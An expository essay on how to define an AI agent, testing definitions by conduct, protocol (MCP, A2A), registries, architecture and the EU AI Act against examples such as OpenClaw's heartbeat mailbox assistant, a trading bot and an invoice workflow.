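# Defining an AI agent by its autonomy over time

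## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is, roughly, software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as sending an email or editing a file. Computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s, and Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no widely accepted definition. They point out that researchers use the same name for programs that call a tool, programs that pursue a goal through many steps and programs that change their behavior over time, although each kind needs a different kind of test.

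### A timer and a mailbox

One example is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that connects a language model to its user's messaging apps and other tools. Its heartbeat feature runs the model on a timer, every 30 minutes by default or every hour under some login settings. Each time, the model receives a standing instruction to read a short checklist. The sample checklist in OpenClaw's documentation begins with a quick scan of the user's inboxes for anything urgent. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software normally discards. Otherwise, the model writes an alert, which the software sends to a chat app if the user has turned delivery on.

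Is the assistant an agent acting on its own initiative, or a text generator run on a timer? United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* describes the assistant as deciding every half hour whether anything requires action. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a skeptical blog post, says "The heartbeat is a cron job", meaning a command that the Unix program cron runs at set times.

Researchers divide along similar lines. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) counts a schedule, like a user's request, as activation from outside, and concludes that most current systems are reactive, however elaborate their work is once it has begun. It still allows that a system that acts only when told can be an agent. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) locates autonomy in what the model chooses to do after a timer activates it. The study examined the code of twelve open-source repositories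 for personal agents and interviewed ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. In the code, the timer creates an occasion to act and the model decides what to do with it. The builders likewise attributed the wake-up to themselves and the choice of what to do to the agent. Nine of the ten described their companions as romantic partners, so their views are weak evidence about software in general, but the finding about the code does not depend on them.

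A timer alone is not enough to make a system an agent. *SemaClaw* (2026) presents a personal-agent system with four kinds of scheduled job, from a prewritten reminder that involves no model to a full multi-step agent run, and hardly anyone would call the reminder an agent. A timer plus a model may not be enough either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that OpenClaw agents with both heartbeats and scheduled jobs very rarely used them to work unprompted. The agents instead asked their human operators for detailed instructions, even when an operator had told them to act autonomously. Scheduled tasks also failed to fire so often that a person frequently had to restart them. A heartbeat therefore shows only that a system could act unprompted.

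### One who acts, and one who acts for another

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) raised a version of the heartbeat question about software without a language model. They collected about ten definitions then in use and tested several of them against a payroll program. IBM's definition covered software that works for a user with "some degree of independence". They asked whether that would include a payroll program, and whether it would matter if the program called itself on a certain day of the month.

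Franklin and Graesser trace much of the confusion to two ordinary senses of the word "agent". It can mean anyone who acts or can act, or someone who acts in place of another with permission, as a literary agent does for a novelist. They argue that the second sense presupposes the first, since anyone who acts in another's place is acting, so they base their own definition, which depends on sensing and acting over time, on the first sense alone.

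The argument is sound, but it shows only that one cannot explain what it means for software to act *for* someone without some account of what it means for software to act at all. It does not show that acting is the more important sense. A court deciding who pays for a mistaken purchase may care mostly about whom the software was acting for.

The mailbox assistant normally fits both senses, because it reads mail and sends alerts, and does so for a user who gave it access. If the user dies and the server keeps running, the program still reads the mail every hour, but no longer for anyone who can give it permission. Whether it is still an agent then depends on which sense we use.

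### Anything that perceives and acts

The best-known definition in the first sense comes from a textbook. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting upon it through effectors. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* has "actuators" for "effectors" and gives the idea a mathematical form. A percept is whatever the agent takes in at a given instant. If *P* is the set of possible percepts, *P*\* the set of all finite sequences of them and *A* the set of possible actions, then an *agent function*

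*f* : *P*\* → *A*

assigns an action to every history of percepts. The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. If the current square is dirty, it sucks; otherwise it moves to the other square. That rule fills in the whole table.

The words "can be viewed as" make the definition very broad. Franklin and Graesser show that if the environment is whatever provides input and receives output, and if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent. A payroll program, for example, senses hours worked and acts by printing payslips. Requiring an agent function doesn't exclude such programs, because any deterministic program has one. Its output depends at most on the inputs it has had so far, and *f* describes that dependence.

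Russell and Norvig would not take this as a refutation. They describe the concept of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it divides the world into agents and non-agents. Their example in 1995 was a clock, which can be seen as an object or as a very simple agent whose percept sequence is empty. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* uses a pocket calculator, which "chooses" to display 4 on perceiving 2 + 2 =, and adds that such an analysis would hardly help anyone understand calculators. On this approach, the question is whether viewing the mailbox assistant as an agent helps us understand it. It plausibly does, because someone who wants to predict what the assistant will send at three o'clock has to consider what mail has come in and what the checklist is for, and will learn little from the timer's code.

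But usefulness to an analyst doesn't help people who have to decide which systems count as agents, such as a benchmark designer choosing what to test or a legislator choosing what to regulate. One response is to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe it as a profile over seven capacities, including goal-directedness, planning and learning. A motion-sensitive light switch sits at the very bottom, while a robot vacuum that maps a room and checks the dust level has a low profile but "some title to being an agent". Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, combines a threshold with degrees. A system must have a measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals and keep track of the environment's state before it is placed on five scales. Franklin and Graesser quote the textbook's remark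 with approval but still propose a sharp definition, which they expect to fail in borderline cases. That seems the right approach, because a definition with unclear borderline cases can still be worth having as long as it excludes something.

### What a present-day agent consists of

Current agents have a fairly standard build. The *model*, usually a large language model, takes in text and returns text. The *harness* is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly. The *tools* are functions that the harness can run when the model's output calls for them, such as searching the web or reading a mailbox. *Memory* is whatever the harness stores and later puts back into the model's input, since the model keeps nothing between calls. Memory may be a file of notes or a complete record. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an append-only log of every model call, tool call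 and result, from which engineers can reconstruct a whole run.

A loop joins these parts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) traces it for assistants of the OpenClaw type:

1. An event reaches the harness. It may be a message from a person, a signal from another service or the tick of a timer.
2. The harness gathers context from the current session and assembles a list of messages, beginning with the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompt.
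3. The model receives the list and returns its next output, which may include a request for a tool, with the arguments filled in.
4. The harness runs the tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the harness meets a stopping condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the usual ones, including a reply that requests no tool, an error and a cap on the number of turns.

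In the mailbox case, the model might output a request to read the checklist on the first pass and a request to list unread mail on the second. On the third, it finds an invoice due today and writes an alert. No human takes part in these passes. But at step 2, OpenClaw's harness inserts the timer's prompt as a *user message*, where a person's request would otherwise go. An observer therefore could not reliably tell from the model's output whether anyone had just asked for something, and would have to look at the people and the harness around the model.

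Even the companies that build AI agents do not always use the word "agent" for the same part of the system. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a post about its coding product, uses "agent" and "harness" interchangeably for the software that calls the model. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as a model, but then lists the model as one of an agent's four components, along with the harness, the tools and the environment it runs in. It is least confusing to use "agent" for the whole running system and "AI component" for the part that chooses actions by inference rather than by fixed rules.

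### How OpenAI and Anthropic define agents

In its practical guide, OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". For Anthropic, a model is an agent if it "directs its own processes and tool use" while it works and doesn't just carry out a fixed script. Lassiter and Bent cite a similar pair of definitions as evidence that even leading companies emphasize different properties.

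Some systems fit one definition but not the other. A rigid script that files a user's expenses every month without help accomplishes a task independently and on the user's behalf, so it satisfies OpenAI's headline sentence. It fails Anthropic's because it doesn't direct its own process. The rest of OpenAI's guide does exclude the script, because it requires an application to use the language model to control the workflow, which also rules out simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers. A model that picks its own tools in a simulation run for nobody in particular would satisfy Anthropic's sentence but not OpenAI's, because it has no user to act for. OpenAI's wording is closer to the second ordinary sense of "agent", and Anthropic's is closer to the first.

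Neither company always uses the same wording. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* drops "on your behalf" from the definition and adds guardrails set by humans. Anthropic used a much broader definition in a study of how customers use agents, counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions. It needed a test based on something it could observe, because it often cannot tell which requests to its model belong to the same run. The developer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions on Twitter and has since settled on "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

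Almost all of these definitions describe what a system does once it has a task or a goal. They leave open where the task came from and what started the work, which is what matters in the mailbox case. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, for example, says that agents pursue tasks autonomously "when given a goal". That phrase is hard to apply to scheduled work. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* explains that a user can describe a job once and have the system run it hourly, daily or weekly, even while the user's computer is asleep. A goal that someone typed in March may set off an action in December, and it is not obvious whether that action answers a request.

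### The definition under examination

A different answer begins with conduct. On this definition, an AI agent is software that meets three conditions, and a fourth clause records what the definition leaves out:

1. It acts on its own initiative.
2. It depends on an AI component to do so.
3. It does so over time.
4. Nothing is said about which protocols it uses or whether anyone controls it.

This is a composite of positions in the literature and not one author's formula. Its pieces have different origins, and each has opponents.

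The first clause has the longest history. Bent recounts that a 1999 textbook edited by Gerhard Weiss found autonomy to be the only point of general agreement about agents, and that in 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings included taking the initiative in what they called the weak notion of agency. Autonomy and initiative are easy to confuse. *Autonomy*, in its basic sense, is acting without intervention by others at each step. *Initiative* is starting an action that no one has just requested. A coding agent that works alone for six hours on an assigned bug has autonomy but perhaps no initiative. The heartbeat is harder to classify because the timer and the model each supply part of what initiative seems to need.

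The second clause is the modern addition, and it is close to OpenAI's requirement that the model control the workflow. A program can contain a model without meeting this clause. If an engineer could replace the model with a fixed rule and get the same behavior, the behavior did not depend on the model.

The idea that an agent persists over time goes back at least to the 1990s, when one of the definitions that Franklin and Graesser collected called an agent a "persistent software entity". "Over time" can mean that a system keeps acting, keeps its memories or keeps pursuing a goal, and a system can do one of these without another. For example, one OpenClaw setting starts a fresh session with no conversation history at every heartbeat, so the assistant keeps acting every half hour without remembering the last conversation.

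The fourth clause deliberately leaves out any requirement for a protocol or a controller, though many other definitions include one. A *protocol* is a shared format in which agents, tools and services exchange messages. Wooldridge and Jennings required something similar when they said an agent must be able to interact with other agents. A *controller* is a person or organization with authority over what the agent does. IBM's old definition included one, since its agents worked for a user or another program. Ferreira allows agents with no principal (the party on whose behalf an agent acts) and no mandate (the revocable authorization it acts under). This matters for a program that outlives its user. If being an agent requires a living person's permission, the mailbox assistant stops being one on the day its user dies, even if its behavior doesn't change.

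## Definitions by protocol, by architecture and by the AI component

Computer scientists have also defined agents by the messages they send and by the parts they contain, and both kinds of definition work well for some purposes. Checking a system's messages or parts is much easier than finding out whether it acts on its own initiative, which can take weeks of watching, and two observers may disagree about what they saw.

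### A common language

In *Software Agents*, Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) addressed the growing demand for programs that could work together even though different people had written them, at different times and in different languages. They proposed writing application programs as agents, meaning components that exchange messages with their peers in an "expressive agent communication language". Genesereth counted an entity as a software agent if and only if it communicated correctly in such a language.

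Ordinary software components already sent each other messages in 1994, but in object-oriented programming the meaning of a message can vary with the recipient. "Draw" might make one object show a picture and another pick a playing card. An agent communication language gives a message the same meaning for every recipient. Its messages can also carry data, logical statements, commands and whole scripts, so agents can in effect program one another.

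The criterion covers a program's behavior as well as the format of its messages. A program that accepted commands in perfect syntax and then did something else would presumably not be communicating correctly. But only behavior toward other programs counts. A program that ran a greenhouse for a year without exchanging a message with another program would not be an agent.

Other researchers of the time also made communication central. Michael Coen, who was building SodaBot, a development environment for agents, at MIT, defined software agents as programs that "engage in dialogs" and that negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information. Wooldridge and Jennings included *social ability* in their weak notion of agency, meaning the ability to interact with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of agent communication language. They cited Genesereth and Ketchpel for the idea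 but made it one of four requirements, alongside autonomy, reactivity and initiative.

Franklin and Graesser noted that the SodaBot definition seemed to have almost nothing in common with the seven they had listed before it, and to rule out almost all standard programs. They also asked what status a payroll program with a graphical interface and a "decidedly primitive communication language" would have under Wooldridge and Jennings's communication requirement. If a primitive language is enough, the requirement excludes very little. Otherwise, anyone who relies on the requirement has to say how expressive the language must be, and it is hard to see why that should have anything to do with whether a program acts.

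Genesereth and Ketchpel would probably accept simple programs as agents. They write that agents "can be as simple as subroutines", though typically they are larger and have some sort of persistent control. In a definition from the same year, quoted by Franklin and Graesser, researchers at Apple used persistence to exclude subroutines. Genesereth and Ketchpel's criterion was designed for interoperability instead. A subroutine can interoperate with other programs, so they had no reason to exclude it. Their criterion therefore identifies programs that can work together, but doesn't determine which of them act.

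### What the messages of MCP and Agent2Agent contain

Today's closest counterpart to an agent communication language is a pair of protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes a *host*, which is the AI application, from the *servers* that offer it things to use. The host runs one *client* for each server. Suppose the mailbox assistant reached its user's mail through MCP. The client would get a list of tools from the mail server, with a name, a description and an argument schema for each. The harness would show this list to the model. When the model chose a tool, the client would send the server a request containing the tool's name, the arguments and metadata, including the protocol version and the client's capabilities. The client should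 normally include its name too. In the sample request in the July 2026 release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client called "my-app" uses a search tool to look for "otters".

Nothing in that request shows whether a model chose it. A person could type the same text, or a cron job could send it every night. The protocol's documentation acknowledges this limit, stating that MCP "does not dictate how AI applications use LLMs" (large language models). MCP is not meant as a definition of an agent, so it would be unfair to criticize it as a bad one.

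A2A looks like a better candidate, as it has "agent" in its name twice. Google published it in April 2025. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that it standardizes four things:

- An *agent card* is a file that names an agent, lists its skills and gives callers the address and login method they need.
- A *message* consists of parts, each of which is text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data.
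- A *task* is a unit of work with an identifier, a history and a state, such as "working", "input required" or "completed".
- An *artifact* is whatever the task produced.

The protocol treats the agent as opaque. A caller sees the agent's card and the states of the task, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines an A2A server, which it also calls a remote agent, as "An agent or agentic system that exposes an A2A-compliant endpoint". This definition specifies which agents are A2A servers but assumes the reader already knows what an agent is.

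The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, which explains when to use each protocol, describes tools as predictable and often stateless, like a calculator or a weather lookup. It describes agents as "more autonomous systems" that can reason, plan, use several tools and keep track of state over longer interactions. The project recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents, so it sorts systems by what they do before recommending a protocol. It also suggests that a remote agent could offer some of its skills through MCP, as if they were tools. If that is possible, the protocol cannot be what makes the system an agent, since the same program would otherwise be an agent for one caller and a tool for another.

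### Registries

An agent could be defined simply as anything listed in an agent registry, a directory in which programs can look up other programs. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five approaches to such registries.

- The MCP Registry, despite its place in the comparison, lists MCP servers. Publishers log in through GitHub, and those who want to publish under a domain name must prove that they control it.
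- A2A has no central list by default. Whoever runs an agent hosts its card at a standard address on their own domain.
- The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service separates an agent's skills from the conditions under which it may use them, such as the models and tools it needs, its costs and its compliance requirements. It addresses each record by a cryptographic digest, so anyone who changes the record also changes its address.
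- Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a managed directory for companies, with access policies and controls over an agent's lifecycle.
- The NANDA Index stores claims about an agent's identity and capabilities in a form that others can verify cryptographically.

These systems can establish who published a record, and several can also establish whether anyone has altered it. This is useful to a hospital about to send patient data to another organization's software. However, they do not establish that the software described in the record does anything on its own. The AGNTCY record perhaps comes closest because it can list the models an agent requires, but requiring a model is not evidence that the agent acts on its own initiative.

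People who write about registries seem to agree that registration is not what makes a system an agent. Singh and colleagues describe agents as persistent entities that can start work themselves, retain long-term memory, adapt to context and spawn subordinate agents. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) defines an agent by its goal-directed reasoning, its memory and its ability to start actions "without continuous human supervision". It separately defines a registry as a system that stores agents' identifiers, capability descriptions, trust metadata and audit logs. Both accounts of agents are close to the definition by conduct over time, and neither requires registration.

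### Definitions by parts

An agent can instead be defined by its architecture. The shortest definition of this kind is Simon Willison's, that an agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Anyone who has the code can check everything in this definition except the goal, by seeing whether the harness feeds tool results back to the model and calls it again.

Other definitions list more parts. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*, a framework for classifying agent platforms, define an autonomous AI agent as software in which a large language model serves as a "cognitive controller" that

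1. keeps persistent state across interactions,
2. formulates multi-step plans to achieve goals that a user has specified,
3. calls external tools and services to carry out those plans, and
4. has enough autonomy to act without human approval at each step.

They use this list to exclude three related kinds of system: chatbots, which lack tools and persistent state; systems that retrieve documents to improve a model's answers, which lack planning and action; and traditional automations, which contain no AI. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) require much less in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define agents as compound software systems, "inclusive of one or more AI models", that operate and take actions in an environment.

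The ASTELD list is not purely structural, because whether a system may act without approval depends on its permissions and on what people let it do, which a diagram of its parts might not show. The parts it names are also rather specific to the last few years. Ferreira gives a program that learns a game by playing against itself as an example of an autonomous agent. Such a program needs neither a language model nor a user to give it goals, so it does not meet two of the ASTELD definition's requirements.

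Ferreira also objects more generally to defining an agent by any list of components. On this "additive view", as Ferreira calls it, a system becomes an agent once it has a model, memory, tools, skills, planning, goals and perhaps a feedback loop. But a model can reason fluently without keeping any lasting commitments. A memory can store facts that the system never brings up when they matter. A workflow can call its tools efficiently without taking account of risk or of what its user is doing. Ferreira argues that a system could have all of these parts and still not behave as an agent in the stronger sense.

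Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but some evidence supports the objection. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* had a model, tools, memory, a heartbeat and scheduled jobs, but very rarely acted unprompted. Feng, McDonald and Zhang make a similar point with a constructed example of agents that a list of parts could not tell apart. They keep the model, tools, environment and user's request the same, and vary only how the developer designs the interaction. In one version, the user does the planning and the agent only offers help. In another, the agent plans the research, carries it out and consults the user along the way.

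Ferreira's own view is that agency depends on how the parts are organized, but it still requires five things: perception, intent, a capacity to weigh what matters at the moment, constraint and feedback. A system that entirely lacks any of them is not an agent. One could object that this is the additive view again, with more abstract parts. A natural reply is that the five items are functions, which a system has only if its parts work together in the right way. That reply seems fair, but functions are harder to check than parts. Anyone can see whether a program has a memory file, but judging whether it uses its memories when they matter requires watching it for some time.

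### Easy to check and easy to pass

The main advantage of tests by protocol is that a machine can run them. An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its domain. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required fields as a name, a description, a version, the available interfaces, the capabilities, the default input and output formats, and the skills. A crawler can fetch the card and check these fields almost instantly, and no one has to judge whether the software showed initiative. Two companies that want their software to cooperate need this sort of agreement and can manage without a theory of agency. Many companies want such cooperation. More than 150 organizations support A2A, according to Ghumare, and developers download MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month.

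Protocols also help count agent activity. In a comment published with MCP's July release, Austin Parker of the monitoring company Honeycomb said that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's monthly interactive queries. Parker does not explain the method, but traffic that arrives through MCP is an obvious proxy for agent traffic. It may be quite a good one, though it would count a nightly script that used MCP and miss an agent that clicked through the ordinary website.

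Errors of the first kind are easy to produce. The A2A project has a sample program for beginners, which *A2A Samples Hello World* reproduces. Its main class, `HelloWorldAgent`, has a method that returns the text "Hello World". It calls no model and makes no decision, but with a valid card and a working endpoint it qualifies as an A2A agent. A regulator who counted agents by their cards would include it, along with specification.website, which publishes a card for itself as a worked example.

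The opposite error, excluding systems that are agents, matters more for safety. OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a program called Clawdbot, which Li and colleagues describe as a local process on a Mac. It took instructions over WhatsApp and carried them out through shell commands, file operations and calls to other software, and it had no plugin system. None of this requires an agent protocol. A model with shell access can do much of what an MCP server would allow, and many things that a carefully restricted server would not. So a test by protocol is likely to miss some of the least restricted agents. Anyone could also avoid the label by no longer using the protocol.

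Finally, these tests go out of date quickly. Until July 2026, an MCP client began by exchanging a handshake with the server. The Model Context Protocol project has since removed both the handshake and the protocol's session identifiers, so a detector that recognized agents by their handshakes would miss any that had fully moved to the new version. The project also deprecated *sampling*, which let a server ask the client's application for output from its language model. Ghumare writes that almost everything in the 2025 guides to A2A, including Ghumare's own, is now wrong "at the field level". For example, the standard address of the agent card changed on July 30, 2025, but the August 2025 survey by Singh and colleagues still gives the old one.

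Definitions by architecture last longer, as the tool loop has survived several generations of models. But they have a milder form of the same weakness, because they describe how engineers currently build agents. If a future model kept its own memory and called tools without a separate harness, it would be strange to call it less of an agent.

### Taking the model away

The definition examined here drops any requirement about protocol and nearly all requirements about architecture. Its one remaining requirement about the system's internals is that the conduct must depend on an AI component. An obvious way to check this is to remove the model and see whether the conduct continues, though the test needs some care.

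Checking whether a program fails without its model is too weak a test. Suppose a program uses a model to write a cheerful greeting at the top of a nightly report. Without the model, the program may crash and send no report, but the same could happen if someone deleted the code that formats dates. A better test is whether something simpler could do the model's job.

Here there is a risk of proving too much. Russell and Norvig's agent function assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. Setting randomness aside, an unimaginably large table of this kind would reproduce everything a model does. If the table counted as "something simpler", nothing would ever depend on AI. So the replacement has to be a rule that a programmer could actually write in advance, without consulting the model. The test then goes as follows:

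1. Specify the conduct in question, and the period over which it matters.
2. Disconnect the model and leave the harness, timer, tools and stored data in place.
3. If the conduct continues, it does not depend on the model.
4. If the conduct stops, put in the best fixed rule that a programmer could write in advance. If the rule restores the conduct, the model was only a convenience. If it doesn't, the conduct depends on the AI component.

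For the mailbox assistant, the conduct in question is alerting its user to urgent mail. With the model disconnected, the timer still fires and the harness still assembles its messages, but the user gets no alerts. A programmer could replace the model with a rule that sends an alert whenever a subject line contains "urgent" or "overdue". The rule would catch some of the right messages, but it would also send alerts for a lot of advertising and miss a landlord's polite note about a lease ending on Friday. It would not apply any new instruction the user added to the checklist in plain English. The assistant passes the test, though dependence is a matter of degree, since the rule recovers part of the conduct.

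A rule-based trading bot might buy a share when its average price over 50 days rises above its average over 200 days, and sell when it falls below. The bot may trade real money for years without anyone touching it, and it needs less supervision than most assistants built on language models. But it isn't an AI agent, because it has no model to disconnect. Li and colleagues also rule it out, since they exclude traditional automations. It may well be another kind of agent. Franklin and Graesser would probably say so, since they accept that even a thermostat satisfies their definition.

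**A fixed workflow with one model call.** Suppose a program collects a company's invoices every night, asks a model to read the amount and due date on each one, and files them by date. The filing depends on AI, because it stops if we disconnect the model, and no simple rule copes with every supplier's layout. But the choice of what to do doesn't depend on AI, because the program files every invoice whatever the model returns. In a second version, the model answers "pay", "hold" or "ask a manager", and the program acts on the answer. There is still only one call and no loop, so Willison's formula excludes both versions. The removal test separates them, because in the second version the model selects the action. This seems the better result, because a company that had just paid a fraudulent invoice would care that a model had decided to pay it, and would hardly care that the model had decided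 in a single call.

In March, a user asks a coding agent for a script that deletes old backups every night. The agent writes and installs the script, and nobody calls the model again. If we disconnect the model in April, the deletions continue as before. A model wrote the whole script, but the script by itself is not an AI agent, because it no longer depends on AI.

The script does raise a difficulty, because an agent that handed all its routine work to scripts would gradually depend less on its model while its effects on the world stayed the same. The answer depends partly on the period specified in step 1. The scripts can run for a night without the model, but over a year disks fill up, passwords expire and file formats change. If the model is what repairs the scripts, the conduct as a whole will stop without it. The answer also depends on whether the scripts and the model that maintains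 them count as one system or several, which the test cannot settle.

Another, more basic objection is that if conduct is what matters, it should make no difference whether a model or a set of rules produces it. Two systems that behaved identically would seem to deserve the same name. One reply is that the definition is of an *AI* agent, and the word "AI" has to mean something. That is correct, but a better reply is that people can usually find out in advance what a fixed rule will do by reading it, whereas a model will also choose actions in situations that none of its makers considered. This is a good reason to have a separate word for systems that use a model, but not a decisive one, since some collections of hand-written rules are so large that no one can predict what they will do either.

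The removal test also lacks the main advantage of the protocol tests, because only someone with access to the system can run it. An A2A caller receives only a card and a series of task states, so it cannot disconnect the remote agent's model or even find out whether there is one. A standards body or a regulator might therefore reasonably use a protocol or a declared list of parts as evidence that a system depends on AI, while keeping that dependence as the criterion.

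### "Infers" in Article 3(1)

Legislators in the European Union faced the same problem of separating AI from other software. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent" at all. They regard this as a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems and not particular architectures, so that the law would not need a new definition whenever engineers changed their designs. Article 3(1) defines an *AI system* by several elements:

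- It is a "machine-based system".
- Its makers designed it "to operate with varying levels of autonomy".
- It "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".
- It has "explicit or implicit objectives".
- It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The Act's examples of outputs include content, predictions and decisions.
- Those outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments".

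Most of these elements exclude very little software. The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, and "varying levels" sets no particular level of autonomy. Nearly any program has an objective, at least an implicit one, and produces output that can influence something. The definition therefore separates AI from ordinary software mainly by the word "infers".

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the capability to infer as a key characteristic of AI systems. It says the definition should not cover systems based on rules defined solely by people to execute operations automatically. Inference here includes both machine learning and approaches that draw conclusions from knowledge people have encoded.

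In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on the definition, which are not binding. They place four kinds of software outside it, even though some of these can infer in a narrow sense:

- systems for improving mathematical optimization, such as those that speed up a well-established calculation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting and filtering a database according to fixed instructions;
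- systems based on classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula;
- simple prediction systems, such as one that always forecasts a share's historical average price.

The trading bot is probably outside the Act's definition too, because it applies a fixed rule that people wrote. But a bot that reasoned from a large body of encoded expert knowledge about markets might count as inferring, even without a learned model. This uncertainty also affects the removal test, because people must decide what counts as an AI component before they can remove one.

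Both versions of the invoice workflow are very likely AI systems under Article 3(1), since the model infers each invoice's contents. The backup script probably isn't one, because it infers nothing when it runs. But it doesn't fit the recital's exclusion either, because natural persons did not define its rules. The drafters seem to have assumed that rules come either from people or from inference inside the system, but this script's rules came from a model outside it.

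Nannini and colleagues say that an AI agent satisfies every element of the definition in Article 3(1), which is plausible. They also say that the clause about influencing environments captures what distinguishes agents from models that merely produce text. This seems too strong, because the article lists "content" among the outputs that can influence an environment, so a chatbot that only writes text can also meet the definition. A spam filter can too. Nannini and colleagues themselves need five further features to pick out agents, including planning, the use of external tools and the execution of intermediate steps without approval for each one.

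Article 3(1) is therefore useful for defining the "AI" in "AI agent", but its criterion differs from the removal test. Suppose the owner of the trading bot adds a language model that writes a daily summary of its trades. The combined system infers how to generate content, so it plausibly becomes an AI system under the Act. If the owner then disconnects the model, the summaries stop, but the bot keeps trading exactly as before.

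## Autonomy and initiative

Disconnecting the model can show that a system's behavior depends on AI, but not that the system acts on its own initiative. Researchers usually discuss initiative under "autonomy", a term they use in at least four different senses.

### Four things called autonomy

The least demanding sense of autonomy is *running without intervention*. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes a factory robot arm that repeats a fixed sequence of motions without sensing anything. The arm needs no help, but it makes the same motions even when a part is missing. Mirsky classes it as having no autonomy, presumably because it lacks *control over its own actions and internal state*.

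The coding agent that works alone for six hours on a bug does have such control. It picks which files to read, which tests to run, and what to keep in its notes. But someone assigned it the bug, so it hasn't shown *initiative*. The mailbox assistant seems to show initiative when it sends an alert at three o'clock. However, its user supplied the aim of catching urgent mail, so it doesn't obviously have *goals of its own*. People have such goals, and researchers disagree about what software would need in order to have them.

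These properties aren't successive levels, because a system can show some initiative without being able to complete a task unaided. For example, a grammar checker may suggest corrections as its user types but change nothing without approval.

Wooldridge and Jennings's weak notion of agency, published in 1995, covers everything here except goals of one's own. *Autonomy* requires both running without direct intervention and having some control over one's actions and internal state, although the robot arm has one without the other. *Pro-activeness*, their word for initiative, means acting in pursuit of a goal as well as responding to the environment. The notion also requires social ability and *reactivity*, which means perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. They suggested picturing such an agent as a kind of Unix-like software process.

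Reactivity and pro-activeness are hard to separate in practice, because almost any useful initiative responds to something. When the mailbox assistant sends an alert about an invoice, for example, it responds to the invoice's arrival and also pursues a standing goal.

### Transistors and light switches

In *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, a 1994 survey, Wooldridge and Jennings had already considered a simpler test, which counts anything that performs autonomous rational action as an agent. Autonomy here means operating without direct intervention or guidance, and rationality means maximizing performance according to some valuation function. They objected that a transistor, the simplest kind of electronic switch, passes this test. It works without guidance, and any working transistor would get a perfect score under a valuation function that awards a point whenever it conducts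 current at a high input voltage and blocks current at a low one. The test is too easy because whoever applies it can choose the function after seeing what the device does.

The 1995 wording partly answers this objection, because the input voltage determines what a transistor does and leaves it no control. The same could be said of a language model, since its input determines the odds of each output. But the harness puts the agent's own notes and earlier results into that input, so what the agent did an hour ago helps determine what it does now, which isn't true of a transistor.

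Wooldridge and Jennings also doubted that anyone could define agents by their actions, since people can describe one event as many different actions. For example, we could say that in 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Ferdinand or started a world war. Likewise, we could describe what happened with the mailbox assistant at three o'clock by saying that its model produced text, its harness called a function or its user got an alert.

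They turned instead to *intentional systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for things whose behavior one can predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. Shoham (1993), in *Agent-oriented programming*, had similarly defined agents as entities whose state someone views as made up of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. On this account, agenthood is "in the mind of the programmer", and anything can qualify. Shoham's example is a light switch, which one can coherently describe as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. In this description, we tell the switch what we want by flicking it.

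Shoham objects that this description "does not buy us anything", because we understand switches well enough to have a simpler mechanical account. To justify a mental term, Shoham asks for a precise theory of the mental category and a demonstration that the machine obeys the theory and that the theory helps people analyze or design the machine. Research on computer networks met this standard. Engineers found it natural to reason that one processor would hold back a message because it knew that another did not yet know the network was up. A logic of knowledge made this reasoning exact. They could have replaced every use of "knows" with a statement about the processors' states, but those statements would have been hard to follow.

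Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires mental terms. They add that a mechanical description may not be simpler even when the mechanism is completely understood. For example, a computer's full technical specification is an impractical way to explain why a menu appears when someone clicks an icon.

The mailbox assistant meets this standard when it chooses what to report, because "it thought the landlord's note was urgent" explains the choice far more simply than a list of the model's calculations would.

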